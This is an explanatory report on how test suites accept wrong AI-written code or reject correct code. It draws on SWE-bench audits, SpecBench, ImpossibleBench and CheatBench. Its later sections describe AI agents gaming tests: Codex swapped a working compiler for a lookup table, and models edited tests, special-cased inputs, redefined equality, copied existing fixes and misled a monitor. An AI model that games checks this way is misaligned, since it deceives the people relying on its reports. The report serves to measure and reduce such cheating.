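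The largest space had more than twelve times as many candidates. For seven bugs, Prophet ran out of time before any candidate passed, and a longer run might have found a fix. For eleven others, the first patch to pass was wrong, so more time would not have helped a developer who applied it.

The order in which a tool tries patches affected how often the first one to pass was correct. SPR ordered patches by rules its designers had written, while Prophet had learned from human programmers' patches which changes were likely to be correct. With the standard search space, SPR's first passing patch was correct for 11 bugs and Prophet's for 15. Both tools used the same candidates and tests, so the improvement came from information outside the tests.

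Language models have learned from far more human code than Prophet did, and a modern model asked for a fix rarely starts by deleting the feature. Their passing code should therefore have a much higher ratio of correct to wrong. Wu and colleagues caution against applying the old ratios to language models. They still expect the same trade-off, because trying more candidates gives more chances to find a valid fix but also more chances to find a flaw in the tests.

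### Resampling with language models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this trade-off on short Python functions from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each benchmark has an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

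Code that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. This limits what a developer can gain by replacing one expensive model with many attempts by a cheap one. If 71% of the cheap model's passing programs are correct, as in the first example, it can never match a model that is right 80% of the time on its first try. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the models in the study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests.

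Stroebl and colleagues also found that the longer a model took to produce a passing program, the more likely that program was to be wrong. They attribute this to the mix of tasks, most of which were either easy or hard for a given model. They fitted a simple calculation to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In that calculation, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them on 13% of attempts. A wrong program passes the tests a quarter of the time.

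With those figures, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those that pass only on the second and 58% of those that pass only on the third. After one failure, there is already an 83% chance that the task is hard. A developer who can't tell which tasks are hard can still treat the number of failed attempts as a warning.

To find how many attempts were worth making, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even ignoring the expense of making the attempts. With higher penalties, it could be zero. But for the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong code rose slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why these families differed.

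These models are old, the tasks were short, and every attempt started from scratch, so the exact limits don't carry over to coding agents. Any system that stops at the first passing program still has a ceiling, but how high it is depends on the model and the tests.

### Better models and harder mistakes

Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval data and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. The pass rate for wrong programs rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This at first seems to contradict the result about weaker models.

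The two papers use "false-positive rate" for different quantities: Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and their wrong programs pass at Iyengar's two rates. Then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them, presumably because its wrong programs are closer to correct.

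A team that upgrades its model can therefore expect better accepted code overall, but it can't assume its tests will keep catching mistakes at the same rate. Iyengar recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes.

How strict a filter should be also depends on the length of the search. Iyengar studied a repair system on SWE-bench Verified in which a language model estimated the chance that each patch was correct. With only one attempt per bug, discarding every patch rated below 50% lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were good and there were no other attempts to replace them. A lenient filter worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one worked better with four or more. A longer search can lose some correct patches and still find others, and it produces more wrong patches that need to be filtered out.

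### SpecBench

Short functions leave little room for an agent to pass the tests while building the wrong program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) uses much larger tasks, in which agents build 30 complete programs from written specifications. The developers' reference versions range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

Each task has visible tests, which check one feature at a time, and held-out tests, which combine the same features. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate and call the difference the "reward hacking gap".

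One study tested Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, running OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all combinations of agent and search method scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests differed widely.

- Larger programs had larger gaps, at least among the worst runs. The paper's text says that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.
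- Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap.
- The search method mattered less than the model. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

Of the three search methods, Linear revises a single version and submits the last one. Autoresearch also revises a single version, but submits whichever revision scored best on the visible tests. AIDE, which three of the paper's four authors helped develop, grows a tree of versions and usually extends the most promising one. No method was best for every agent. Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and scored higher on the held-out tests with the other two methods.

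### Did more search widen the gap?

In several settings, longer searches turned up more wrong code that passed the tests. With AIDE and Linear, the typical gap grew late in the search, and the gaps in the worst runs stayed high. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps then grew.

With Autoresearch, the typical gap stayed roughly flat, though well above zero. A likely reason it stayed flat is that Autoresearch replaces its best version only when another gets a higher visible score. Once a version passes every visible test, no other version can score higher, so further search doesn't change what the agent submits. The same thing happens in the arithmetic when the search stops at the first passing program.

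An earlier experiment, in the paper's appendix, found a stronger effect. Agents optimised 43 small programs for graphics processors and could see how fast each program ran on its own. A hidden test measured whether each program also sped up the training of a full model. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents exploited the measurement, because making a small program faster may not noticeably speed up training if the program accounts for little of the total running time.

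In one *SpecBench* run, Codex used AIDE's search to build a C compiler. It wrote a working compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The resulting "compiler" only returned these stored outputs, and it passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it over the working compiler because its visible score was higher.

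According to Iyengar's analysis of searches that submit the top-scoring candidate, as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of the submitted candidate approaches that of candidates with the very highest scores. If a genuine compiler rarely scores above 60% and a lookup table scores 97%, a longer search is more likely to submit a lookup table. A later section covers when agents take such shortcuts.

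### Is the gap really reward hacking?

A program can have a positive gap without any attempt to game the tests, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each feature in a program works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. The program passes 90% of tests that use one feature but only about 73% (0.9³) of tests that use three, a gap of 17 points. Zhao and colleagues say a gap of zero means that no hacking is happening, and treat a positive gap as a measure of hacking, so their measure would count these 17 points as hacking.

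The paper's examples suggest that unintentional failures are more common than deliberate exploits. In one database, each feature had separate code, with no shared record of which columns were available. The database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and report that deliberate exploits were rare across the benchmark.

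They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it rose by 25 points, and on several tasks it hardly changed. If the only problem were that agents neglected combinations no visible test checked, the new tests should have helped more consistently. The smaller gap on the database task is also hard to interpret. Harder visible tests can lower the visible score, which shrinks the gap even if the program hasn't improved. That task also has only 11 held-out tests, so each one accounts for about 9 points of the held-out score.

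A small gap doesn't show that a program is good, either. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero. The held-out score is therefore a better guide to quality, and the gap mainly shows how misleading the visible score was.

The result about program size also needs care. The abstract says the gap grows by 28 points for each tenfold increase in size, while the text says 27 and makes clear that this describes the worst runs and not the typical one. Size explained only about a fifth of the variance (R² = 0.21). Larger tasks differed in other ways as well. Most of the small programs were in Python, while nearly all of the largest were in C. And the number of visible tests hardly grew with the size of the program:

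| Size of reference version | Average lines | Average number of visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

Agents building the largest programs had about nine times as much code per visible test. Sparse testing could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of program size. Separating the two would require varying the number of visible tests for the same program.

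Zhao and colleagues also ran their compiler tests on the C compiler that Carlini's agents had built. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents using AIDE was 55 points. The comparison favors Carlini's compiler, because about half of the held-out tests came from a suite that his agents had used during development. Nearly all of the compiler's failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected, a weakness that The Shape of Code had found by hand. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they also say that the suite Carlini's agents worked from never checked whether the compiler rejected invalid code.

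## How often do tests accept wrong code or reject correct code?

To count a test suite's errors, researchers need another way to tell whether a patch is correct, and every method they have tried is also sometimes wrong. They write extra tests, run existing tests that the benchmark leaves out, compare the patch with the developers' own fix, or ask programmers to read it. Most of this work is on SWE-bench, because many agents' patches for its bugs are public.

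### Rechecking a patch that passed

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests had missed something. In one task, the curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a plotting library, failed when x or y had missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed an added test in which only x had a missing value.

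How many wrong patches this method catches depends on who or what writes the extra tests.

Running the rest of a project's tests needs no new expected results. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the results of running the other test files too. According to Wu and colleagues, who re-examined the study's counts, it covered 877 patches from three systems, and all the patches had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 failed tests that the project's developers had written. The failures are strong evidence against those 68 patches, but this check cannot detect errors in behaviour the developers never tested.

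The same study used a tool called PatchDiff to generate tests on which each patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It ran each version 20 times and counted a difference only if one version passed every run and the other failed at least once. PatchDiff found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of those had passed all the developers' tests.

A patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong, because the bug report may leave the behaviour open or the developers may have changed something incidental. This is why the inspectors mentioned in the first section could not decide whether 51 of the 77 patches they read were correct. If the 77 are typical of the 260, and only the 22 that the inspectors called incorrect are wrong, then about 11% of the 877 patches are wrong, including those that only the developers' tests caught. If the 51 undecided patches are wrong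 as well, the figure is about 31%.

Having more people judge a patch doesn't remove the doubt about whether it is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for 118 patches. None of the developers maintained the projects, so they too had to infer what the maintainers wanted. In another study, generated tests raised doubts about 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. A second look found that ten of those 16 labels were wrong and that the tests had wrongly flagged the other six patches.

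*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. For each attempt that passed a benchmark, an agent lists what the task description requires, looks for requirements the attempt may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then removes any test of behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. This should remove many of the differences that PatchDiff's inspectors couldn't settle. But a language model is making a judgement that people found hard, and checking tests against the reference solution doesn't catch its mistakes. If the description leaves a choice open but the second agent thinks it requires the reference solution's choice, the test is kept and a valid alternative fails.

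### The audits and their denominators

| Audit | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 599 passing patches for 23 tasks with weak tests | 170 wrong (28.4%) |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 584 passing patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 wrong (15.7%) |
| The PatchDiff study, SWE-bench Verified | 877 passing patches | 68 failed other developer tests (7.8%) |
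| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 805 passing attempts | 61 violated a requirement (7.6%) |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 751 passing attempts | 219 violated a requirement (29.2%) |
| Yao and colleagues, DeepSWE | 2,848 passing attempts | 1,240 violated a requirement (43.5%) |

Yu and colleagues' percentages are high partly because their denominators, 599 and 584 patches, include only patches for tasks where the extra tests had already exposed a weakness. The rate among all passing patches must therefore be lower. Thirteen tasks belong to both subsets, so 36 different tasks had weak tests.

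Some verdicts were wrong because the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs misread the names of some tests. In one Django task, a test's entry ran over two lines, and the program recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Yu and colleagues found such errors in the records for more than half the tasks in each subset. Correcting the program alone exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified. With the added tests, the totals came to 176 and 169, giving the paper's headline figure of 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing. Many Lite patches must have failed both checks, since the added tests alone exposed 170.

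The table covers only wrong code that passed. For correct code that failed, the main evidence comes from two audits by OpenAI. One, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in another 18.8%, they checked functionality that the description didn't mention.

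OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct fixes cause this kind of repeated failure, so this selection was bound to raise the share of flawed problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 and 16% of the full 500. The Decoder wrongly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The 16% is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems. Over-strict tests are probably rare among those, since o3 kept passing them. But o3 may have passed some of them because the tests are too loose, which this audit could not detect.

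OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of these as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. A review by software engineers, five per task, confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken covers the whole public set, unlike the February figure, but leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

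The agents and the engineers disagreed most about loose tests. The agents found low coverage to be a problem in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low because the filter checked failed attempts for problems, and tasks whose tests accept wrong patches produce fewer failures to check.

### Why the rates don't combine

These figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully averaged, and two similar ones don't confirm each other. On SWE-bench Verified, the PatchDiff study's 7.8% is the share of patches from three systems that failed existing tests, while TestJack's 7.6% is the share of attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that failed newly written tests. OpenAI's 30% and TestJack's 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro have even less in common. OpenAI counted broken tasks, most of them unfair to correct solutions, while TestJack counted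 wrong solutions that passed.

In their November 2026 review of 33 studies, Wu and colleagues decline to calculate an overall rate because the studies test different mixes of correct and wrong code. They give an example from older research on automated repair. In one study, two test generators together flagged 51 of 189 patches (27%), and in another, a set of generators flagged 274 of 381 (72%). These percentages aren't comparable because the 189 patches included correct ones, which a good method shouldn't flag, whereas people had already labelled all 381 as wrong.

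Results depend on the method, even for the same patches. A different tool, DiffTGen, flagged only 143 of those 381 patches. The studies also reuse the same few benchmarks, so a flaw in one benchmark's labels can affect several results that appear independent.

TestJack's results also vary with its settings. Yao and colleagues built a version that audits only a few attempts at each task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. On DeepSWE it rejected 64.0% of the passing attempts, compared with 43.5% for the full version, and only about half of its rejections agreed with the full version's. Yao and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to unclear task descriptions. When a description is ambiguous, a test that rightly rejects one attempt may wrongly reject another. This also makes the 43.5% figure less reliable, because the full version had to interpret the same descriptions.

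TestJack's overall rejection rate, 34.4% (1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts), is pooled across benchmarks. DeepSWE contributed 63% of the attempts and 80% of the rejections, so the overall rate is of little use to a team choosing a model by its SWE-bench Verified score.

### A false acceptance in Django

Programs often hold their output and send it in batches. Calling a function named flush sends whatever is waiting. Django, a framework for building websites, passes the output of its commands through a wrapper object, and calling flush on the wrapper had no effect on the real output stream. According to the bug report, the wrapper should have passed the call on.

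The developers' test replaces the real stream with a mock, which is a stand-in that records the calls it receives. A test command then does the following:

1. It writes "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. It calls flush on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK" to the wrapper.

At the end, the test checks whether the mock received at least one flush call.

Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave the bug to two models. Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to the wrapper's write function and left its flush function unchanged. Steps 1 and 3 now each sent a flush to the mock, so the test passed, although step 2 still did nothing. The patch also passed every other official check in the experiment, and the model reported the bug as fixed. The other model, Devstral Small 2, made the wrapper pass the call on, as requested in the bug report. Both patches made the same failing test pass,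 so its result did not distinguish between them.

Gao told the two patches apart by clearing the mock's record after a write and then calling flush. The mock then recorded a call with Devstral's patch but none with Qwen's.

Qwen's patch flushes output after every write, which would have resolved the original complaint for many users. But the patch's second fault is more serious, because it crashes on output objects that can write but have no flush function. Django accepted these objects before the change and still accepts them with the developers' fix, so the crash is a regression.

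The test is weak even for correct patches. When Gao removed step 2, the explicit flush call that the test is meant to check, the developers' fix and Devstral's patch still passed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when the program has finished with it.

### A false rejection in waagent

The program waagent manages Linux virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A user reported that its help text, shown by `waagent -help`, left out the `-show-configuration` option. The obvious fix is to add it.

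In their audit of training data, Liu and colleagues use this task as an example of over-strict tests. A function called `usage` printed the help text. When the developers added the missing option, they also changed `usage` to return the text. Their test depends on this change because it checks that the return value of `usage()` contains `-show-configuration`.

The model that carried out the audit wrote a different patch, which added the option to the text and left `usage` printing it as before. It then ran `waagent -help` and found the option in the output. The patch fixed the bug but earned no reward, because a Python function that only prints its text returns an empty value, which left the test with nothing to search. Nothing in the bug report suggests that `usage` should return anything, so an agent that can't see the test has no reason to make that change.

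The test can accept wrong patches as well as reject correct ones. Suppose a patch made `usage` return the complete text but did not print it. The check on `message` would pass, but a user who asked for help would see nothing. Changing how strict the test is would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. It needs to check what the user sees when they run the command.

Liu and colleagues chose the example because it is short, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their audit classed 17.6% of tasks as over-strict.

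### Tests written around one fix

Developers usually write a test when they already have the right fix, so the test may check almost nothing (see the section on training). In a task from the image library Pillow, a function that should invert an image crashed on images containing only black and white. The test that decides the reward calls the function on such an image and ignores the result. Liu and colleagues' auditing model submitted a patch that returned the image unchanged and earned full reward. The test was reasonable for the developers, who knew their function inverted the image and only needed to check that it no longer crashed.

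The same habit makes tests too strict. A developer who has just written a function naturally calls it by name in the test. In OpenAI's main example, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the bug report doesn't mention. An agent can make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail, because if its code has no function with that name, the test file stops with an error before any test runs.

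Neither habit causes much trouble inside the project, because the author changes the code and the test together, and the test is never used to check another fix. They become a problem when a benchmark uses the test to judge hundreds of other people's solutions. OpenAI also points out that developers and contributors settle many details in long discussions, and a benchmark's task description may leave those details out.

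One change can also fix several bugs. A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, describes a single missing root of an equation. The developers' change also fixed two other bugs in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

A model trained on the developers' fix has an advantage on tests like these. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility, drawn from its training data, that a later version of Django had added such a parameter. An over-strict test can therefore reject one model's sound solution and accept another's that was reproduced from training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.

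Adding tests to a benchmark can make it reject correct code. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that used the developers' fixes as a guide to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The team checked all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of those fixes, so those tests had to be revised or removed. The revised suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since people classified only 100 of them by hand.

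Writing tests from scratch doesn't solve the problem either. DeepSWE uses newly written tasks and tests to avoid inheriting weak tests, but Yao and colleagues still rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts. One task is to add a way to assign values to every nth element of a list, including in reverse order. The tests always take the new values from a separate list, so they miss a bug in one attempt that copies the values one at a time. When the list 10, 20, 30 is assigned to its own reverse, the code puts the 10 in last place, overwriting the 30 before copying it, and ends up with 10, 20, 10.

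That doesn't show that inherited tests are better. DeepSWE's tasks are longer than SWE-bench Verified's, which leaves more requirements to overlook, and SpecBench's larger programs also had larger gaps between visible and held-out scores. The two audits also used attempts from different sets of models.

### What a company can infer about its own suite

Jarmak advises testing whether results from a public benchmark carry over to a large company's code, rather than assuming they do. Even within SWE-bench, the errors are concentrated in two projects, Django and SymPy. These accounted for 84% of the wrong patches that Yu and colleagues found by adding tests to SWE-bench Lite, and 83% of those in SWE-bench Verified, though they also supply many of the tasks.

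Some benchmark errors should be less common in a company. If CI runs the whole suite before a merge, it will block patches like the 68 that failed the developers' other tests. When a test wrongly rejects a patch, the agent or a developer can read the test, see, for example, that it requires a particular function name, and change either the test or the code, whereas a benchmark result is final.

False acceptances could well be more common on new bugs than on SWE-bench, which has a test for each bug because the developers had already fixed it. When a company asks an agent to fix a new bug, there is no such test, and the existing suite mainly shows whether the patch broke something else. Someone has to write a test for the bug, and often a model does it.

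Wu and colleagues report an experiment close to this situation, with 449 tasks and tests that a model had written. Among the first patches that passed the model-written tests, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the benchmark's held-out tests, as did 58 of 176 from GPT-4o. The system then revised the failing patches using the test results:

| | Passed the model-written tests | Also passed the held-out tests | Failed the held-out tests |
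|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 179 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 187 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 118 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 127 | 71 (35.9%) |

For Claude, revision produced 22 more passing patches overall, of which 8 also passed the held-out tests and 14 did not. Both models are now old, and some patches that failed the held-out tests may be correct, because those tests have the faults described above. The figures still suggest that when nobody has written a test for the bug in advance, most of the extra passing patches can be wrong.

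A company can estimate how often its tests accept wrong code by having developers who know the code review a random sample of accepted changes. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers find 8 wrong changes among 100, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. To measure how often the tests reject correct code, they also need to review a sample of rejected changes. They should record cases they can't decide as undecided, since these may be as common as in the PatchDiff study.

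## When do agents pass the tests without doing the task?

Many of the wrong patches in those audits were real attempts at the task that contained a mistake the tests missed. An agent can also exploit the tests by fitting its code to them, tampering with them, or looking up the answer, and each needs a different safeguard.

### Fitting, tampering and looking up

Fitting means writing code for the test inputs the agent knows about. The median function with a two-entry table is an example, and so is the "compiler" that only returned stored outputs. Such code works on few other inputs, so held-out tests usually expose it.

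Tampering means changing the tests or the way they run. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, mentions an extreme case in which researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making the testing software report every test as passed. Such a pass is no evidence of whether the program works. In a working project, a weakened test also lets later mistakes through. Running the original tests on the finished code undoes any edits to the test files, but not interference the agent has built into the program.

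An agent can look up an existing solution instead of working one out. It may find the developers' fix in the project's history or online, or gain access to the hidden tests. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information that the evaluators didn't intend to provide and that wouldn't be available in the situation the evaluation imitates. The resulting code can be correct, so held-out tests won't reveal the problem. But people may overestimate how well the agent can fix new bugs, which have no existing solution to copy.

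Retrieving a published solution isn't always cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can be a sensible response to an ordinary request. A developer who just wants a bug fixed may be glad that the agent found a fix, but an interviewer who set the same bug as a test would not.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure how often agents exploit the tests on ordinary tasks, because a passing solution may be legitimate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making a legitimate pass impossible. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description.

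The tests were altered in one of two ways. In the median example, the "one-off" version would change a single expected value, so that [3, 1, 2] has to give 3. The "conflicting" version would keep the original test and add the altered one, so that the same list has to give both 2 and 3. Agents were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass went against their instructions.

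For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the altered tests on the developers' fix and on the unchanged program, and discarded any alteration that either passed. That left 349 tasks, each in both versions. They couldn't run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks, which have no standard solutions. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-4.1 rarely passed any. Models cheated much less on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

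GPT-5's higher rate on one-off tasks may partly reflect misunderstanding rather than cheating. A single altered value can look like a real requirement, especially if the bug report is vague, and an agent may trust the test. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 classify the passing attempts, they told it that every one was a successful cheat, so it had no category for misunderstandings. Passes on conflicting tasks are harder to explain as misunderstandings, because no sensible function returns two different answers for the same input.

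On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They edited tests too, but they also cheated without changing the test files, by special-casing the test inputs, keeping a record of earlier calls so that the same input could give different results, and redefining comparison so that unequal values counted as equal.

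### What reduced the cheating

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four told the agent not to modify the tests. With either of the two loosest sets, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks. The strictest set also told the agent to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around the test. With those instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%.

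Both models cheated on more than 85% of tasks even under the second-loosest instructions, which didn't ask the agent to "pass all tests". The loosest instructions did, so an agent that special-cased a faulty test under them was arguably doing as it was told. Telling the agent what to do about a faulty test seems to have made more difference than leaving out that phrase. The strict instructions had a much weaker effect on SWE-bench, where they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

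Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, since an agent can't easily fit its code to a test it can't see, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests. The read-only restriction worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing, but it couldn't stop special-casing.

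Letting agents report a contradiction also greatly reduced cheating on SWE-bench, at least by OpenAI's models. Agents could end an attempt by submitting a fixed message asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. In the main experiment, agents were instructed to stop if a test was wrong, but the software required a fixed number of turns and returned a failure message after each submission. Some of the cheating in that experiment's figures therefore came from agents that had no way to stop.

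Repeated feedback raised the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The section on longer searches describes this trade-off.

Models that monitored agents by reading the record of each attempt caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the task in the bug report was to make Django stop using an outdated option name, but the altered test required that name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and called this "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

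### Do stronger models cheat more or less?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. On SpecBench, however, Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. The results are compatible because the benchmarks measure different things.

SpecBench's tasks can be solved without cheating. A stronger model can complete more of them, so it has less reason to cheat, and it makes fewer of the ordinary mistakes that also widen the gap. On ImpossibleBench, the only way to pass is to cheat, so being able to do the work doesn't lower a model's cheating rate. That rate counts only attempts that pass, and getting an impossible test to pass takes skill. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails therefore scores 0%, the best possible result, as does a model that refuses to cheat.

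The effect can be large even if two models are equally willing to cheat. Suppose each tries an exploit half the time when it can't solve a task honestly:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks it can't solve honestly | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that it tries an exploit when stuck | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the exploit works | 40% | 90% |
| Ordinary tasks passed by an exploit | 12% | 4.5% |
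| Impossible tasks passed by an exploit | 20% | 45% |

The stronger model looks better on ordinary tasks but cheats more on impossible ones. ImpossibleBench also found that agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones, probably because they have to understand a program fairly well to make an impossible test pass.

Some models cheat more than others, but more capable models don't always cheat more. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less on ImpossibleBench than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five newer models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), all five cheated, but the stronger ones were no more likely to, and AISI thinks a model's training matters more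 than its capability. The rates were also far below ImpossibleBench's. For example, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Rates for 2026 models

ImpossibleBench's figures are from 2025 and cover models that are now old. CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, covers newer models, but only one of its ten categories is software engineering. The others include mathematics, creative writing, protein design and board games. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to an answer, and the agent cheats if it follows the clue and uses what it finds.

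In the software category, agents work on 20 bugs from SWE-bench Pro and learn that the task is a work test for a job interview. The developers' fixes are available in the project's history or on the web. An agent cheats if it deliberately looks for the existing fix, even without finding it, or if it tampers with the evaluation.

| Agent's model | Cheating in software engineering | Average over all ten categories |
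|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |

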